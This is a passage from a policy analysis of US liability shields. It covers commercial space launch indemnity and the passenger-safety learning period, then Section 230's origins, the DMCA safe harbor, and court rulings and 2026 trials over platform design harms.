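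Insurers and risk modelers told GAO that the method was outdated and its estimates probably too low. FAA officials replied that it was conservative and that more elaborate models might not be more accurate, because the probabilities were so uncertain. One expert thought better models did not exist because the government's indemnity had removed the need for them, which would mean the indemnity also gave insurers less reason to study the risk. In June 2025 the Congressional Research Service reported that the FAA had not completed a reassessment GAO had recommended in 2018.

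The FAA enforces safety more than insurers do. It reviews each license application for danger to the public, and it can suspend or revoke a license. Its fines are small, up to $100,000 per violation, with each further day counting as a new violation. In 2024 it proposed fining SpaceX $633,009 over two launches. The law also requires the agency to "encourage, facilitate, and promote" commercial launches, much as the Atomic Energy Commission once had to promote the reactors it regulated.

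### A five-year measure that Congress keeps renewing

The bill's sponsors first proposed ten years of indemnity. Congress settled on five because the administration objected to any indemnity at all. The sunset clause was therefore a compromise and did not depend on how American firms fared against Arianespace. Congress has since extended the indemnity at least seven times.

| Enacted | Indemnity extended to | Circumstances |
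| --- | --- | --- |
| 1992 | 1999 | Little or no controversy |
| 1999 | 2000 | Stopgap after House and Senate negotiators failed to agree on a longer bill |
| 2000 | 2004 | Congress also ordered a study of whether to continue |
| Later laws | 2012, then 2016 | Further temporary extensions |
| 2015 | September 2025 | Part of the Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act |
| 2024 | September 2028 | One section of an 1,813-page defense bill |

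In 2000 the argument was still about competitiveness, a word Congress put in the title of that year's law. During the study that followed, industry representatives told the FAA that foreign competitors were using the indemnity's expiration date to win customers. They wanted Congress to remove the expiration date or extend the indemnity for at least ten years.

The FAA found that the main foreign competitors offered unlimited government indemnity, so domestic firms were at a slight disadvantage even with the American promise. By some measures, though, the conventional rocket industry had matured. Insurers were offering more cover at lower prices, at least before the September 11 attacks. The FAA called it "impossible to quantify" how much competitiveness depended on the indemnity.

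In 2012, GAO also did not establish whether ending the indemnity would drive customers to foreign rockets, though launch companies and their customers expected prices to rise. Insurers were generally willing to cover about $500 million per launch, for a premium of roughly 1% of the cover. At that rate, raising the average company's insurance from $99 million to $500 million would have cost about $4 million a launch. The price could have been higher if every company had wanted that much cover, and the largest losses would still have been uninsured.

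American firms' share of the market also fell and rose while the indemnity stayed much the same. From 2002 through 2011, they made about 17% of the world's commercial launches, compared with 43% for Russia and 24% for France's launch company. They made none in 2011. In 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service, American commercial providers made 154 launches, nearly 60% of launches of every kind worldwide, while China made 68. SpaceX made about five in six American launches, including those for its own satellites.

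The two shares measure different things, but the change in position is clear. The indemnity can't explain both the slump and the recovery. Greenberg was right that it would not by itself keep American rockets competitive, though the industry's later success contradicts his longer-term forecast. Perhaps American firms would have done worse before 2012 without the indemnity.

Supporters of the indemnity originally argued that American firms needed help to catch up. Today they have to argue that the firms need it to stay ahead, or that they deserve the protection other governments give their rivals. Official language about the industry has changed in a similar way. The Department of Transportation titled an announcement about faster launch licensing *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Supercharges American Dominance in Commercial Space*. The announcement and the 2024 vote are both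 weak evidence of why Congress renewed the indemnity, because the announcement concerns licensing and the vote was on a whole defense bill.

### The learning period for passenger safety

In 2004, the year of the first private crewed spaceflight, Congress gave the Department of Transportation authority over the safety of people aboard commercial spacecraft, but the same law barred the department from using most of it for eight years. Supporters call this restriction a "learning period," while the FAA calls it a moratorium. Thierer later used "learning period" for a proposed pause on state AI laws.

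According to SpacePolicyOnline's *SASC Tees Up Extension of FAA Learning Period and Third Party Indemnification*, the official reason for the learning period was to keep regulation from stifling a new business. The learning period protects some of the same companies as the indemnity, but it was justified as help for a young industry, so it is not a clear case of race framing.

Despite the restriction, the FAA can set medical and training requirements and can regulate the crew where public safety depends on them. It can also write rules about a design or practice that has killed or seriously injured someone aboard, or that has contributed to a dangerous event in flight. Otherwise the system relies on informed consent. Companies must tell passengers in writing about the risks and the vehicle's safety record, and warn them that the government has not certified the vehicle.

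Passengers must also sign mutual waivers of claims, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025). Together, the waivers and the learning period leave passengers with little protection through either lawsuits or regulation, though the learning period is not itself a liability shield because it does not reduce damages. The indemnity does not help passengers because it covers only claims by people not involved in the launch.

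Companies still have commercial reasons to be careful. In a 2023 assessment required by Congress, the research organization RAND noted that a prominent accident could scare off customers for the whole industry. NASA can also demand safer designs in a way that tourists can't. It requires the companies that carry its astronauts to use designs with an estimated risk of losing the crew no higher than 1 in 270.

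### The 2014 death and the case for waiting

As of May 2025, one licensed or permitted commercial flight with people aboard had ended in a death. That flight was a 2014 test of Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo, which crashed, killing one crew member and injuring another. The accident met the condition for new federal rules, but the FAA issued none. The National Transportation Safety Board, which led the investigation, had not recommended any.

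The crash was the only catastrophic failure in 36 suborbital flights, a rate of 2.78%. The Congressional Research Service found none among commercial orbital flights. Thirty-six flights are far too few for a reliable estimate, and by a standard statistical calculation the true rate could be anywhere from below 0.1% to about 14%. The record therefore can't show that the learning period has been safe, or that federal rules would have prevented the death.

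Congress has extended the period repeatedly since its first expiration date in October 2012. The 2015 law extended it to September 2023, and several short extensions then took it to January 1, 2025. Private human spaceflight grew more slowly than its supporters expected. GAO counted one commercial operation with people aboard in each of 2019 and 2020, then 11 in 2021 and 12 in 2023.

By 2023 the FAA said that it and the industry were ready for the restriction to end. RAND also recommended letting it expire, provided that Congress gave the agency enough resources. Every commercial operator on the FAA's advisory committee disagreed. A senior SpaceX executive argued that early rules could freeze designs and delay technologies that would make flights safer. SpaceX also warned that the FAA was already overwhelmed by its work on launches and reentries.

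Much of the dispute is about industry safety standards, which companies would follow voluntarily and regulators could later draw on. Companies said they needed more flights and shared experience before writing standards. The FAA replied that the lack of regulation might be one reason there were so few, because rules give companies something to write standards for. RAND did not find that the moratorium had helped produce standards. After nearly two decades, the advisory committee itself described the industry's use of published safety standards as "minimal."

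The FAA's committee of industry representatives and experts disagreed with the agency. In April 2025, it did not find "an urgent need for a new safety framework," according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations*. The industry's small size supports that view, since few people are at risk. But if regulators wait until the industry is large, the first passengers will have to rely on companies they have agreed not to sue.

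### Where the protections stood in late 2026

Congress settled the latest dispute in the defense bill of December 2024. SpaceNews reported that the bill extended the learning period by three years, less than companies had wanted. A House committee had approved an extension to 2031. Under the 2024 law, the learning period was due to end on January 1, 2028 and the indemnity on September 30, 2028, so both protections still applied in late 2026.

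Passenger safety rules would not be ready as soon as the learning period ends. When the period was due to end in January 2025, the FAA expected to finish a rule in about 2028. The same delay after the new end date would put a final rule in about 2031, some 27 years after Congress first gave the department authority over passenger safety.

The FAA was also changing the rules that protect everyone else. In October 2026, Head's *FAA will accept more risk to aircraft from space debris* reported that the agency was removing a rolling limit on the risk debris poses to aircraft as launches became more frequent. According to Ryan's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules*, the FAA proposed changes in November to its rules on aborting flights and on the danger from returning spacecraft, ahead of a broader licensing overhaul in 2027.

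Greater risk to aircraft could make the government's indemnity more important. The loss of an airliner with 150 people aboard would cost $675 million under the casualty formula GAO described in 2012. That is $175 million more than the most insurance a launch company can be required to buy, so the government would cover at least that much of the claims if Congress agreed to pay.

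## What Congress said when it gave internet services immunity

In 1988, launch companies told Congress which foreign rockets they were losing to, but nobody named a foreign rival when the House debated immunity for online services in 1995. The nine members who spoke in that debate were mostly worried about children finding pornography. Two of them also attacked a New York libel ruling that seemed to penalize a company for trying to screen out offensive posts.

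Their amendment became Section 230 of the Communications Act in February 1996. Its immunity does not cover copyright claims, so in 1998 Congress wrote a separate shield for those claims, with stricter conditions. Foreign trade mattered more to the 1998 law, but mainly as a reason to strengthen copyright.

### Two libel rulings

Libel law has long held a newspaper responsible for what it prints, but a newsstand responsible only if it knew or had reason to know that something it sold was defamatory. In the early 1990s it was unclear whether an online service was more like a newspaper or a newsstand.

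In *Cubby, Inc. v. CompuServe Inc.* (1991), a federal trial judge in New York treated CompuServe like a newsstand. The service carried a newsletter called Rumorville, and the company behind another newsletter sued over statements in it. CompuServe had hired an outside firm to manage the forum where Rumorville appeared and had no chance to read the newsletter before it went online. According to the case summary at Internet Library, the plaintiffs offered no evidence that CompuServe knew or had reason to know of the statements. The judge ruled for CompuServe without a trial.

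CompuServe's competitor Prodigy had about two million subscribers and advertised itself as a family service. It issued content guidelines, ran software that checked every post for offensive language, and gave its bulletin board leaders a tool for deleting messages. MediaLawLetter (1995) reported that in October 1994 an unidentified user of Prodigy's "Money Talk" board accused the investment bank Stratton Oakmont and its president of criminal fraud. The bank and its president sued Prodigy.

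In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), Justice Stuart Ain of New York's Supreme Court, a trial court, agreed that bulletin boards should generally be treated like bookstores or libraries. But he held that Prodigy was a publisher because it had made a "conscious choice, to gain the benefits of editorial control."

Together the rulings gave services a reason not to screen, because screening could increase their liability even as it reduced the number of harmful posts. Prodigy's users posted about 60,000 messages a day. Suppose one in 10,000, or six a day, was defamatory and screening caught half of them. Prodigy could be sued as the publisher of the remaining three. A service that screened nothing would carry all six but could be liable only for those it knew or had reason to know about.

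Ain had considered this objection and thought that if families wanted a screened service, Prodigy would earn enough from it to cover the added risk. That seems optimistic, since the suit over one user's posts was for $200 million, or about $100 per subscriber.

Ain ruled only that Prodigy was a publisher and that the board's leader had acted as its agent. He left for trial whether the posts were false and whether Prodigy had been careful enough. The case ended before either question was answered. According to newspaper headlines listed by the Digital Media Law Project, Prodigy apologized and Stratton Oakmont dropped the suit. Ain had also noted that Congress might soon override the ruling.

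### The words of the immunity

The law now appears in the U.S. Code under the title *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*. Under subsection (c)(1), no "provider or user of an interactive computer service" may be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Subsection (c)(2) protects "any action voluntarily taken in good faith" to restrict material the service considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing "or otherwise objectionable." It also protects services that give others the technical means to block such material.

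The two clauses deal with different lawsuits. If a post defames someone, (c)(1) prevents that person from suing the service as the post's publisher. If the service deletes a post, (c)(2) protects the service from a suit by the user who wrote it. Congress put both clauses under the heading "Good Samaritan," but a service qualifies for (c)(1) even if it screens nothing. *Section 230*, a Congressional Research Service overview (Brannon and Holmes, 2021), notes that the First Amendment might block some of these suits anyway, though it probably protects services less than the statute does.

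The immunity does not affect federal criminal law, intellectual property law or communications privacy law. Congress added an exception for sex trafficking in 2018. States may enforce laws that are consistent with Section 230, but nobody may bring a claim under a state law that is inconsistent with it. Because libel is a matter of state law, this bar makes Section 230 a preemption statute as well as an immunity.

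The amendment that the House debated said only that states could enforce laws consistent with it. The enacted law added a sentence explicitly barring inconsistent state claims and dropped a House clause that denied the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) any authority over the internet. House and Senate negotiators nevertheless wrote in their report that they had adopted the House text with "minor modifications," in a passage reprinted in Goldman's *47 USC 230's Legislative History*.

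The negotiators said one specific purpose of the immunity was to overrule the Prodigy decision and any others like it. Such decisions, they said, created serious obstacles to "empowering parents" to decide what their children could receive online. They did not mention foreign competition.

### Nine speakers on August 4, 1995

The House was responding to the Senate as much as to Justice Ain. In February 1995, Senator James Exon of Nebraska introduced a bill making it a crime to knowingly send indecent material to minors online. The digital-rights group EFF says fears about pornography and children's safety were enough to get the bill passed, despite its vague language.

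Those fears peaked that summer. In a June speech printed in the Congressional Record as *Cyberporn* (1995), Senator Charles Grassley cited a Carnegie Mellon study of 900,000 images. He said it showed that 83.5% of photographs on the internet were pornographic, a figure that other researchers soon disputed. Grassley had two magazine articles printed with his speech, and one of them does mention China, as one of the countries receiving obscenity from the United States. Its writer, in the British *Spectator*, called online obscenity "an almost exclusively American contagion" and complained that students in Peking could now read material whose publishers would go to prison there.

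Representatives Christopher Cox, a California Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, offered their amendment as an alternative to Exon's. The full exchange appears in the Congressional Record's *Personal Explanation* (1995), named after an unrelated remark at the start of the transcript. No member claimed the time reserved for opponents, so Wyden gave it to more supporters. The table shows how many of the nine speakers gave each reason.

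| Reason for supporting the amendment | Speakers |
| --- | --- |
| It would help protect children from online material | 7 |
| Parents should have the control, or at least the information | 6 |
| Private firms were already producing tools to filter the internet | 5 |
| The federal government should not control what people see online | 4 |
| It was better than the Senate's approach | 4 |
| The Prodigy ruling was wrong | 2 |
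| A foreign rival would otherwise gain | 0 |

Many of the members spoke as parents. Cox and Wyden each mentioned having two children, and Rick White of Washington had four at home, aged 3 to 11. Wyden brought filtering software to the floor to show that a family could already buy it. White said that "the last person I want making that decision is the Federal Government."

Cox made the fullest case against the Prodigy ruling. He called the existing law a "massive disincentive" for the companies best placed to help and the result "backward." He warned three times against turning the FCC into a "Federal Computer Commission." His last warning was about innovation at home, since he thought FCC regulation would freeze or at least slow the technology.

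Two speakers' arguments also covered services that screened nothing. Zoe Lofgren of California compared Exon's approach to holding a mailman liable for what is inside a plain brown envelope. Bob Goodlatte of Virginia said that services like Prodigy could not edit the thousands of pages arriving each day. These remarks fit the unconditional wording of (c)(1) better than the talk of Good Samaritans does. They also help explain why Congress did not make the immunity depend on a service's efforts to screen content, a choice that mattered greatly in later court rulings.

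Several members did refer to the rest of the world when describing how the network worked. Wyden doubted that federal censors could keep offensive material from children because the internet "operates worldwide." Edward Markey of Massachusetts called it "international," and Cox described messages passing through computers around the world. The only competitor anyone mentioned was Prodigy, which Cox said competed with CompuServe.

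The House adopted the amendment by 421 votes to 4, according to EFF's *Text of Debate and Roll Call Vote from HR 1978* (1995). With a margin that wide, it would be hard to show that any single argument changed the result.

White and Lofgren both represented areas with technology companies, and both mentioned their districts in the floor debate, so local industry may have mattered more than the transcript shows.

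### What "competitive" meant in the wider bill

Cox and Wyden attached their amendment to a huge bill on telephones, cable and broadcasting. The bill's supporters talked constantly about competition, usually between companies in the United States. The Senate version's official title, as read into the Congressional Record, described a "pro-competitive, deregulatory national policy framework" that would open "all telecommunications markets to competition." Long-distance carriers would compete with local telephone companies, and telephone companies with cable companies.

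Section 230's policy clause on preserving a "vibrant and competitive free market" refers to competition among companies. The statute's five findings describe what the internet offers Americans, including education, political discussion and control over the information they receive. One finding is that online services have flourished "with a minimum of government regulation." None of the findings compares the United States with another country.

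Some members did make international arguments for the wider bill. On August 2, according to the Congressional Record (1995), John Linder of Georgia said that the bill was designed to ensure that the United States "maintains the lead on the information superhighway." When he described the Cox-Wyden amendment in the same speech, he said only that it would protect services that "take steps to clean up the Internet," and did not apply the leadership argument to its immunity.

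Just before Cox offered the amendment on August 4, Michael Oxley of Ohio said that deregulation would make America's telecommunications industry the most competitive "in the entire world." He was opposing a Justice Department role in deciding when regional telephone companies could enter the long-distance market. Two days earlier he had argued that limits on foreign ownership kept American companies from raising capital and competing worldwide. At a hearing recorded in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Trade Implication of Foreign Ownership Restrictions on Telecommunications Companies*, the sponsor of a bill to repeal those limits argued for it "in the spirit of free trade." He wanted to let in more foreign money, which suggests that his main concern was not foreign firms pulling ahead.

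Senators made similar claims in the Congressional Record (1995). One said that the bill would "promote international competitiveness, productivity, and job growth." Another looked forward to as many as three million high-technology jobs "and more exports." Senator Robert Byrd brought up the barriers that American companies faced in foreign markets. These arguments about trade and growth show that international competitiveness was a familiar theme in 1995, which makes its absence from the debate on the immunity more informative.

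The Clinton administration also described the wider bill mainly in domestic terms. In comments on the House bill published by NTIA (1995), the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, the administration proposed that the key test of a reform be whether it "helps the American people." When the final bill passed, Clinton said in *Statement on Congressional Action on Telecommunications Reform Legislation* (1996) that the country needed it to build the economy, bring technology into classrooms and help families control how the media influenced their children.

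The national race argument does not appear in Section 230's findings, the negotiators' explanation or the sponsors' speeches, where it would count most. A member may have made it in private or elsewhere in the long debate on the wider bill, but it was not a public reason for the immunity.

### Treaties, exports and the copyright safe harbor

Because Section 230 did not change intellectual property law, an online service could still owe damages when a customer posted a pirated song. This problem became more urgent in December 1996, when the member states of the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, adopted two treaties extending copyright protection to digital networks. Countries that joined had to provide legal remedies against people who broke the technical locks on copyrighted works.

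Film studios, record companies and software makers wanted the treaties because other member countries would have to protect American works too. Telephone companies and online services feared that stronger copyright law would make them pay for their customers' copying, so they pressed Congress to limit their liability in the same legislation. The first part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of October 1998 carried out the treaties, and the second created the liability shield in Section 512 of the copyright law.

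The Senate Judiciary Committee explained both halves in its report on the bill. Copyright owners would hesitate to put their works online without protection from mass piracy, and service providers would hesitate to invest in faster networks without knowing what they might owe. The second reason supports the shield, and like the insurance argument for nuclear power, it does not depend on a foreign rival.

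Exports were a large part of the case for the treaties. The foreign countries in that argument were markets where people copied American films and software without paying, not rivals about to overtake American online services. Limiting those services' liability at home would do nothing to stop copying abroad. The trade argument supported the stronger copyright rules, and the shield was one of the concessions needed to get those rules through Congress.

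Section 512 is a conditional safe harbor that protects a service from damages for transmitting material, storing temporary copies, hosting what users post, and linking to other sites. The service must have a policy for cutting off repeat infringers and must not interfere with standard technical measures that copyright owners use to identify or protect their works. A service that hosts users' posts must also register an agent to receive complaints and promptly remove infringing material once it knows about it or receives a proper notice. It loses protection if it profits directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control.

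The user can object to a removal, and the service then restores the material unless the copyright owner goes to court. A service does not have to search for infringement, so much of the enforcement falls to copyright owners, who have to find the copies and send the notices.

The copyright safe harbor differs most clearly from Section 230 after a complaint. A hosting service that ignores a record company's notice about a pirated song risks losing its protection, but nothing in Section 230 requires the service to respond when a person tells it that a post is defamatory. Congress did add one duty to Section 230 in the same month it enacted the copyright safe harbor. It required services to tell customers that parental controls were commercially available, but did not make immunity depend on doing so.

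Bargaining power probably explains much of this contrast. Studios and record companies could have held up a bill that gave carriers protection without duties. Future victims of online defamation had no comparable organization, and nobody spoke for them on August 4.

In July 1997, between the two laws, the Clinton administration published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which presented the internet as an export opportunity. It put American exports of software, entertainment, information and professional services at well over $40 billion, and it urged other governments to keep internet trade free of tariffs and unnecessary regulation. Its first principle, that "the private sector should lead," was about companies leading instead of governments, not about America leading other countries. The danger it described was excessive regulation by governments everywhere, including the American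 one.

The framework appeared 17 months after Section 230 became law, so it can't be evidence of why Congress passed that section. It supported the copyright treaties and is therefore part of the background to Section 512. Congress had a strong trade argument for the act as a whole, but the Section 512 shield came from a bargain between two groups of American companies.

### When Section 230 became a geopolitical success story

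It is hard to say exactly when people began citing Section 230 as a reason for American dominance. An early and well-developed version of the argument is Anupam Chander's *How Law Made Silicon Valley*, published in 2014, 18 years after the law passed. Chander was explaining why American companies had done so well, a question that could hardly have arisen in 1995. He may be right about the law's effect even though its sponsors gave other reasons for it.

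Adam Thierer's work shows the change of emphasis over a longer period. Thierer (1995) opened *A Report Card on the Pressler Telecommunications Plan (S.652)*, a Heritage Foundation paper from that May, by complaining that the Senate's bill missed a chance to benefit consumers through "real competition." He was not judging the immunity, because Cox and Wyden had not yet offered their amendment. Thirty years later, in his testimony on AI and China, he credited the internet policies of the 1990s with a geopolitical benefit.

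In 1995 a race argument would have had little foreign competition to cite. The online services Cox listed on the House floor were Prodigy, CompuServe, America Online and "the new Microsoft network," all American. The geopolitical account became persuasive only after American platforms had spread across much of the world and China had built large platforms of its own.

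## How courts widened internet immunity and what later narrowed it

Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of its users' posts, but it left open whether a service is liable when it learns that a post is harmful and leaves it up. A federal appeals court ruled in 1997 that the immunity applied even then, and later courts extended its reasoning to lawsuits over how services design their products. Congress made the first significant cut to the immunity in 2018, and by 2026 juries were hearing product-design claims that many courts would once have dismissed.

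### The Oklahoma City hoax

On April 25, 1995, six days after the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, someone posted a prank advertisement on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack. It told buyers to call "Ken" at the Seattle home of Kenneth Zeran, who could not change his number because he ran his business from it. Zeran called AOL the same day and an employee promised to remove the post, but more appeared over the next four days. By April 30 he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. A radio announcer then read the first post on air and urged listeners to call.

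Zeran sued AOL for removing the posts too slowly, refusing to post a retraction and failing to screen for repeats. He argued that Section 230 bars only a publisher's liability and leaves in place the lighter liability of a distributor, such as a newsstand, which begins once it knows of the libel. Chief Judge Wilkinson, writing for the Fourth Circuit in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), answered that a distributor is one kind of publisher, because libel law counts failing to remove someone else's statement as publishing it. He reasoned that a service deciding whether to keep, edit or withdraw a post after a complaint is acting as a publisher, a role that Section 230 protects.

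He also argued that making services liable for posts once they received a complaint would lead them to delete lawful speech. Suppose each complaint brings a 1-in-1,000 chance of a lawsuit that costs $50,000 to defend. Keeping the post then costs $50 on average, far more than a service is likely to earn from one message. Deleting it costs almost nothing, so the service would delete it even if it were probably true, and anyone who disliked a post could get it removed by complaining.

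FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL* criticizes the court for finding a broad free-speech purpose in a law meant to encourage screening. Justice Clarence Thomas made a similar objection in 2020, when the Supreme Court declined to hear another Section 230 case. He thought Congress might have chosen the word "publisher" to leave distributors liable. The textual question is close. Wilkinson's practical argument is strong for ordinary libel, where a service can't easily tell who is right, but weaker on Zeran's own facts, since AOL had already agreed that the first post should be removed.

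Copyright law offers some evidence of how notice-based liability works. The 1998 safe harbor requires hosts to act on complaints, and large hosting businesses grew under it. But *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, a 2016 study by Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, found that nearly a third of the removal requests it sampled were of questionable validity. Notice-based liability therefore seems workable but likely to cause many doubtful removals.

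The Supreme Court declined to review *Zeran* in June 1998. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Zeran v. America Online, Inc. (4th Cir.)* lists other federal courts that followed the Fourth Circuit's ruling in libel suits.

### From libel to product design

Courts then had to decide whether the immunity covered claims that a company had designed its service in a dangerous way. In 2008 the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, ruled for the social network MySpace after a man sexually assaulted a 14-year-old girl he had met on the site. Her mother argued that MySpace should have checked users' ages. The court held that she was really suing over the messages the two had exchanged.

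*Herrick v. Grindr* went further. Matthew Herrick alleged that a former boyfriend began setting up fake profiles of him on the dating app Grindr in October 2016. The profiles invited men to Herrick's home and workplace for sex and told them to expect him to resist. Over several months, more than a thousand men came. According to the suit, Herrick and people acting for him complained to Grindr about 100 times and received only automated replies. He also alleged that a competing app had removed similar profiles.

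Herrick's lawyers argued that Grindr's app was defectively designed because it had location tracking and no workable way to exclude an abusive user. In 2019 the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of the claims, because the harm depended on what Herrick's former boyfriend had posted and the missing safeguards were ways of policing such posts. Herrick never got to question Grindr's staff or show a jury whether a safeguard would have been cheap.

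This case supports the critics' argument that immunity left victims without a remedy. Herrick could pursue his former boyfriend, but Grindr controlled the tool the man was using. Defenders of the ruling reply that a duty to exclude abusers requires a service to monitor private messages and judge disputed accusations, which would be harder for a start-up than for a large company. That reply is persuasive when a service has received one complaint, but much less so when it has received 100 about the same person.

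### The 2018 sex-trafficking law

The first major narrowing followed a suit against Backpage, a classified advertising site. Three young women alleged that traffickers had advertised them there when they were minors, and that Backpage had helped by accepting anonymous payments and removing identifying data from photographs. In 2016 the First Circuit held that Section 230 barred the suit and that any remedy would have to come from Congress.

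Congress passed the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA) by 388 votes to 25 in the House and 97 to 2 in the Senate, and it became law in April 2018. FOSTA lets victims sue services under federal sex-trafficking law and lets states bring certain criminal charges that Section 230 had blocked. It also made it a federal crime to run an online service with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution, punishable by up to ten years in prison, or 25 in aggravated cases.

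Prosecutors rarely used the new criminal offense in FOSTA. The Government Accountability Office found that by March 2021 the Justice Department had charged it in one case, against the operator of the website CityXGuide. Nobody had yet won damages under FOSTA's civil provision. Prosecutors already had racketeering and money-laundering laws, and they had used older laws to seize Backpage five days before the president signed FOSTA. Section 230 had never blocked federal criminal charges, so Backpage's operators could have faced prosecution without the new law.

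The opening for civil suits also proved narrower than victims had hoped. In a case against the discussion site Reddit, the Ninth Circuit held in 2022 that plaintiffs must show the service itself broke the criminal trafficking law. Hosting the material and failing to remove it was not enough.

Services reacted to FOSTA much more strongly than prosecutors did. Craigslist closed its personal advertisements, including ordinary dating notices, two days after the Senate vote, saying it could not risk its other services. Blunt and Wolf's *Erased* (2020), a survey by sex workers' advocates, covered 98 people who worked online. Nearly three-quarters reported less stable incomes after FOSTA and the loss of Backpage, and about a third reported more violence from clients. The respondents were volunteers, and the two events came too close together for the survey to separate their effects.

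The Government Accountability Office also reported that the market had scattered among many sites, some overseas, which made it harder for police to gather evidence. Neither the survey nor the federal review showed that trafficking had declined. A supporter could fairly say that FOSTA worked if it deterred American companies from hosting trafficking advertisements, since deterrence leaves few crimes to charge. But the closure of lawful dating notices is the kind of over-removal that Wilkinson had predicted.

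### A speed filter and a choking video

Courts meanwhile began to separate a company's design from its users' posts. In May 2017 three young men in Wisconsin died when their car, which had reached 123 miles an hour, hit a tree. One of them had opened Snapchat shortly before the crash and used a filter that displayed the user's speed on a photo or video. Many users believed the app would reward them for passing 100 miles an hour. Two of the families sued Snap, the app's owner, for negligent design.

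In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let the suit proceed because it found that the duty to design a reasonably safe product differs from a publisher's duties, and that Snap could have met that duty without changing or monitoring anything users posted. Herrick's case differed on this point, because the danger to him came through another person's profiles. The court did not decide whether Snap had been negligent. Snap removed the filter soon after the ruling.

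*Lemmon* gave plaintiffs an incentive to blame product design for as many harms as possible. Defenders of Section 230 see this as a way around the law. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that lawyers have relabeled editorial decisions about other people's content as "product design defects" and gutted the immunity without repealing it. The criticism has little force against a speed filter, which is dangerous whatever the user posts, but more against a video feed, which would harm nobody if it had no videos.

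Nylah Anderson, aged ten, died after attempting a "blackout challenge," in which people choke themselves until they pass out. TikTok's recommendation system had shown her a video of the challenge. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit held that Section 230 did not bar her mother's claims over the recommendation, because the selection was TikTok's own speech. The court relied on the Supreme Court's opinion a month earlier in *Moody v. NetChoice*, which described a platform's choices about what to show as expression that the First Amendment can protect.

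This reasoning is attractive because it stops a company from claiming a feed as its own speech when a state regulates it and as someone else's when a parent sues. But every publisher selects what to print, and Section 230 forbids treating a service as the publisher of users' posts. If selection alone ends the immunity, very little remains for any service that ranks what it shows. The Second Circuit had reached the opposite result in 2019 in a case about Facebook's recommendations of terrorist material, and the Fourth Circuit did so in 2025 in a suit by the daughter of a man killed in the 2015 Charleston church shooting. The Supreme Court decided *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023) without resolving the question.

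### Forty-eight hours to remove an image

The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic fakes made with AI. Platforms had a year to set up a complaint process. They must now remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces that duty, and the act gives victims no right to sue a platform that ignores their requests.

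The act did not amend Section 230, but for one kind of harm it required platforms to respond to notice, a duty the court in *Zeran* had refused to recognize. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2. Civil liberties groups objected that, unlike copyright law, it has no procedure for users to contest the removal of their posts, and that it protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith. Platforms therefore have a strong incentive to comply with doubtful requests. Supporters reply that copies of an intimate image can spread in hours, so a victim cannot wait for a hearing. A counter-notice procedure that restored lawful images later would address much of the objection without slowing the first removal.

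### The 2026 trials over harm to minors

Thousands of families, along with school districts and states, have sued social media companies over features that they say addict children. According to Bansal's *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (2026), courts have grouped more than 3,000 of these cases in California's state courts and more than 3,000 in a federal proceeding. Judges chose a few as test cases so that both sides could learn what the rest were worth.

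In 2023 federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers considered the challenged features one at a time, letting claims over weak parental controls and age checks proceed but holding that Section 230 barred claims over recommendation algorithms and some notifications. The companies appealed, and Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins* reports that the Ninth Circuit held in August 2026 that it could not yet hear Meta's case because Section 230 can be a defense to liability but does not give immunity from being sued. Stanciuc (2026), in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*, notes that about 2,400 suits could continue while the scope of the defense remained undecided.

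That procedural ruling may matter as much as a verdict. AOL won on the complaint alone, before either side exchanged documents, and a trial judge can still dismiss a case that early. But if the judge refuses, a company in the Ninth Circuit must hand over its records and go through a trial before it can appeal on Section 230. Sarah Gardner, a campaigner whom Bansal interviewed, thinks Snap settled one case to keep thousands of internal documents from the public.

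The main outcomes of 2026 were:

| Case | Outcome | Amount | Later steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K.G.M. against Meta and YouTube, Los Angeles | Jury verdict, March 25 | $6 million | Meta is appealing |
| New Mexico against Meta, deception claims | Jury verdict in March | $375 million | Meta said it would appeal the ruling in the case |
| New Mexico against Meta, public nuisance | Judge's ruling, August 6 | $567 million and changes to the platforms | Meta said it would appeal |
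| States against Meta, federal court | Settlement, August 26 | $12 billion guaranteed, up to $17.1 billion | Judge approved it |
| Alabama against TikTok | Settlement in September | At least $100 million | Closed by the settlement |
| Two teenagers against Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube | Settlements by early November | Confidential | Trial ended |

K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman, won the first verdict in the country on these claims. The jury decided that Meta and YouTube had designed their platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being, according to Huamani and Ortutay's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (2026). Half of the $6 million award was compensation, and the rest was punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, according to Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026).

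Meta then asked the trial judge to throw out the verdict under Section 230, arguing that K.G.M. was addicted to videos and posts that other people had made, not to the platforms themselves (Law360, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). The judge refused (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). The appeal will test how far *Lemmon*'s distinction extends, since features such as endless scrolling work by delivering other people's content.

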